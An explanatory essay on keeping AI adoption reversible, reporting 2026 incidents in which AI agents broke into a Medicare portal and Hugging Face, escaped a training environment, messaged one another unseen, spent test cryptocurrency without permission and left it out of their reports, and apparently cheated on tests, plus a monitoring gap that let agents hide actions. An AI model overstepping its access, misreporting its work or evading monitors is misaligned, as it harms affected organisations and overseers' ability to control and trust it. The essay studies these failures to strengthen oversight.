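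### Break-ins and delays

These were among the incidents that became public:

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found out | When others heard | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems during tests | From April | – | 30 July | Some tests and training paused |
| Google's AI breaches an outside system | May | – | Confirmed in September | – |
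| OpenAI's agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | By 12 August | 10 September | Government taskforce and review |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Model quarantined, training delayed |
| OpenAI's agent gets out of a closed training environment | 20 September | Within minutes, California alleges | By 25 September | Training paused for 11 days |

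OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, asked the agent in the Medicare case to research medical spending. When the agent failed to get unpublished data from an Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an address for public reports of security flaws. Nobody saw the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. By then three months had passed since the break-in, and OpenAI was responsible for all but nine days of the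 delay.

Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor".

The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, came after weeks of warning signs. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents that should have worked separately began leaving messages for one another in May. A team at OpenAI saw some of this late that month. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage and security staff stepped in, but the leaders in charge didn't realise that the agents were communicating. They dealt with the immediate problem, the tests resumed, and within days the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

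Someone at OpenAI had therefore seen part of the problem about six weeks before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the tests had not recognised it. A warning like this can stall at many more points in a government.

Accounts also differ on who raised the alarm. OpenAI says that one of its security alerts led it to the agents on 19 July and that it linked them to Hugging Face the next day. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

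California filed that complaint on 16 November. The state says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly reported only 27 of these incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that losing control of an agent does not mean the agent carried out a successful attack, and that no court has tested the allegations. In KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replies that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge and that the lawsuit appears to single out one company.

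### How long the pauses lasted

After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

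OpenAI paused training again after 20 September, when an agent in training gained limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape, and they found previously unknown flaws. It fixed these and barred internet access before resuming training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). But in a review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that evaluate AI safety, had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

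OpenAI stopped training more than once in two months while racing its rivals, so a company under competitive pressure can pause training, at least for a few weeks.

Stopping a particular agent in time may be harder. California alleges that OpenAI detected the agent's behaviour on 20 September within minutes, but that nothing halted the run automatically and it continued for another two hours until people intervened. When Hugging Face reconstructed the July attack, it recovered about 17,600 actions from at most five days. At that average rate, a two-hour attack would include nearly 300 actions.

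OpenAI has since added ways to stop dangerous tasks and a team that responds around the clock, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. OpenAI has also agreed to let four outside groups study its internal systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will look for signs that models are sabotaging the company's work or hiding what they do. Apollo may examine only the models and training periods that both sides agree on beforehand, and OpenAI can withhold some material. This still gives outsiders much more access than they had in May, when the agents' first messages appeared.

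### Rule-breaking is the easy case

Anyone who saw the records of the Medicare case could tell that the agent had done something wrong. The records of a procurement AI that had gained too much influence would contain nothing so obvious, because an official would have approved each extension of its work.

One episode from 2026 more closely resembles the small, innocuous steps that worry people. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts on a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI's agents had written to the site, and the company acknowledged that it had never disclosed this. The EU's code for AI developers gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to things like health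 or property. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that posts on a dormant wiki don't fit cleanly into any of these categories.

Posts on an abandoned website are worth taking seriously because the attack on Hugging Face also began with agents leaving each other notes, the first of which only asked for a missing file. If a rule required reports only after measurable harm, nobody would have had to report the notes in May, when they would have been most useful as a warning.

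An AI can also leave small acts out of its own reports. *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes an OpenAI research agent that spent test cryptocurrency without permission and left the spending out of its report. A supervisor who relied on such reports to count an AI's small acts would undercount them.

The other difference is that nobody depended on these agents. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to take decisions back from AI: the systems in control might not agree to it, people might have lost the skills to do the work, and removing AI from so many institutions at once might be too costly and complicated. None of these obstacles prevented OpenAI from pausing its training. Its staff still controlled the computers, and most of the agents were models being tested, which no ministry or hospital relied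 on.

### Learning about the harm too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people could still change it easily, but they don't know enough about the harm it will do to justify the effort. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. He gave the example of a British royal commission on the motor car in the first decade of the 20th century, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

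Suppose a ministry uses an AI that will do €100 million of harm unless it is removed. After one year the ministry is 10% confident that the harm is real, and its confidence rises by 10 percentage points a year. Going back to human evaluators would cost €12 million after one year, €24 million after two and so on, as staff leave and other systems come to rely on the AI. After one year, the expected benefit of removing the AI is €10 million (10% of €100 million), which is less than the €12 million cost, so the ministry keeps it. Both figures grow in proportion, so it makes the same choice every year. After ten years it is certain of the harm, but removing the AI would now cost €120 million. Each decision was reasonable when the ministry made it, but together they allowed €100 million of harm that it could have prevented for €12 million after the first year, by acting on a weak suspicion.

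Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, rather than relying on better forecasting, so that people can discover a mistake quickly and fix it cheaply. Suppose the ministry pays €1 million a year to keep a few evaluators in practice, and this halves the yearly rise in the cost of going back. In the second year that cost is €18 million, which is less than the expected benefit of €20 million, so the ministry removes the AI. It has spent €20 million in all to prevent €100 million of harm. If its suspicion was wrong, it has wasted the €20 million, and this risk makes the advice hard to put into practice.

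People sometimes give up technologies they depend on heavily. Refrigerators and aerosol cans around the world used chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In 1987 governments agreed to cut production of these chemicals, and they later agreed to phase them out. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes. The obvious substitute for an AI that evaluates bids is a person who can evaluate them, but people with that skill may become scarcer the longer the AI does the work.

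### Why each office follows the last

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled two competing technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. In the model, some people naturally prefer one technology and some the other, and they choose in random order.

In one possible model of government offices choosing between two AI systems, half the offices value A at five points more than B, and the other half value B at five points more than A. Each office that chooses a system raises that system's value to the others by one point, because they have more colleagues to ask for help and more compatible software. At first every office picks its own favourite. But once A is six offices ahead, even those that prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. On average, one system gets this far ahead after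 36 (6²) offices have chosen, and which one it is depends on which offices happened to choose early.

The same pressure could push offices to replace human evaluators with AI. As more offices use AI, bidders write their documents for machines, universities stop training evaluators, and experienced evaluators take other jobs. The last office with human evaluators may then switch to AI even if it was always happy with their work.

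Other economists, notably Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, doubt that markets often get stuck with a clearly worse technology. If the alternative is much better, somebody can make money by helping people switch. In procurement, a company could hire retired evaluators and sell their services to any ministry that regrets adopting its AI. Lock-in therefore seems most likely when the harm is hard to see or falls on people who aren't the customers.

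The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that this kind of correction works less well in government. A voter who dislikes how the state buys its roads can't take his taxes to a rival state, and a politician who makes a difficult change may leave office before it brings any benefit. Politicians often make rules hard to change, to protect what they have done from their successors. Pierson also pointed out that people who have gained some power can use it to change the rules in their favour and gain more. Orbán's party later did this in Hungary.

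### Doctors without their assistant

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence that people lose skill when AI helps them. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that points out suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. Afterwards, doctors used the AI in some examinations but not others, depending on the date.

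The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it with 648 done without AI in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before and 22.4% of those after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

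This would be a very fast loss of skill for doctors who still did nearly half their examinations without AI, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The clinics performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier. The patients may also have been different. Even with AI, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. Randomised trials have usually found that AI helps doctors detect more adenomas, so something else may have changed at the clinics, or the doctors may have become so much worse that the AI only partly made up for it.

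The researchers also didn't follow the doctors for long enough to learn whether they regained their skill. This matters for stopping an AI because a ministry can turn its AI off if its officials need a month to get their skill back, but it would have a much bigger problem if the officials had left and it had to train new ones.

### The model that people wanted back

People may also resist losing an AI because they like it. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some wrote about the old model as if they had lost a friend. Within days OpenAI gave it back to paying customers. In January 2026 the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and on 13 February it removed the model from ChatGPT for good, despite new protests.

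The users' attachment delayed the removal by about six months but didn't prevent it. OpenAI had waited until few people still used the model, and it had strong commercial reasons to move them to a newer one. A regulator would have a harder time withdrawing an AI at the height of its popularity, against the wishes of the company that sold it.

OpenAI had found it easier to undo a smaller change. In April 2025 it released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and within days it began withdrawing the update. Few people had time to get used to the new version, and OpenAI had the previous one ready to restore.

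In both cases OpenAI replaced one of its models with another, so users depended on AI as much as before. These cases give little reason to think that people's reliance on AI in general can be reduced.

### When the people who should respond get weaker

An AI's early gains can also make it harder for people to respond to later ones. To stop an AI, people have to understand what is happening, have the means to act, and work together. A procurement AI could weaken all three conditions without attacking anyone. If it writes the summaries that auditors read, the auditors may understand less. If a ministry lets its evaluators go, it can do less about a problem even when it understands it. And if the finance ministry and the courts rely on the same system, they may be reluctant to support a ministry that wants to turn it off.

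If this happened across a whole society, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, people could lose the ability to recover long before AI made all the decisions, and there might be no visible sign of it. The audit office would keep its name and legal powers, but its directors might not discover that it could no longer do its job until they tried to use those powers.

The 2026 incidents include a small example of this. By 19 July, OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access to part of the company's research systems, and the monitoring weakness that METR and Redwood found would have let agents hide some of what they did. An agent that wanted to stay in place could have used such access against the people investigating it. OpenAI thinks its agents were mostly trying to cheat on their tests, so we can't conclude that they wanted to weaken anyone.

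However, the incidents also strengthened the response. Hugging Face published what it had found, 15 US states demanded that evidence be kept, California sued, and Australia's government gained another reason to introduce an AI safety law in 2027. OpenAI spent more on monitoring. After a visible attack, the people whose job is to prevent the next one get more money and attention. Officials who are pleased with a useful AI will not ask for a bigger audit budget, so an AI's early gains are most likely to weaken the people who guard against attacks if nobody sees those gains as an attack.

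### Keeping a way back

Some organisations already prepare to work without technology they normally rely on. In 2013 the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that autopilots were eroding their skills. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after more than a decade without it, partly out of concern that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. The academy's decision is encouraging because it shows that an institution can bring back a skill it has dropped, although the navy still had people who could teach the skill and books that explained it.

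A ministry could do something similar by having officials evaluate one tender in ten without AI. This would cost more, so the practice would probably need legal protection to keep it from being dropped just because there hasn't been a crisis.

Buying from competing suppliers would make it easier to stop any one AI. If a ministry has two systems and distrusts one, it can move the work to the other within days, without rebuilding the old process. But this doesn't help if both have the same fault. OpenAI's defence against California was that every major AI lab has run into this challenge, which suggests that a ministry could switch suppliers and still have the same problem. Switching also leaves the ministry just as dependent on AI as a whole.

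Introducing an AI in stages helps with Collingridge's dilemma because people learn about its effects while most offices can still manage without it. A government could start with a tenth of its offices and compare them with the rest for two years to see whether officials using the AI were losing their skill. If the trial went badly, the other offices could lend experienced people. The trial would provide less information about effects that appear only when nearly everyone uses AI, such as universities no longer training evaluators.

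All of these measures could exist on paper and still fail when needed. Moon and Boudreaux therefore recommend benchmarking "reversibility capacity", which means assessing whether an organisation could restore human decision-making if people began losing it faster. The organisation would have to retain human expertise, knowledge of how the institution works, and the arrangements people need to deliberate together.

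A ministry could test itself by turning off its AI in a few randomly chosen offices for two weeks, without warning them. Say it receives 600 tenders a month and used to have 120 evaluators, who each handled five. If it has 12 left and they are as good as ever, they can handle 60. The minister would then know that if she stopped the AI, nine in ten tenders would have to wait until the ministry had trained more people. The AI's influence is interruptible if she would accept that delay. If she wouldn't, she could hire more evaluators. A separate team could check a sample of the decisions for mistakes, since officials who are out of practice may work quickly and badly.

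She should compare each year's result with the first test, not with the year before, and treat a good result with some caution. Officials can work late for two weeks when they know the AI is coming back, but they might not keep it up for a year. Suppliers and other ministries have little reason to object to a test, though they might fight a permanent removal. An AI that wanted to keep its position would have no reason to interfere with an interruption it expected to be short.
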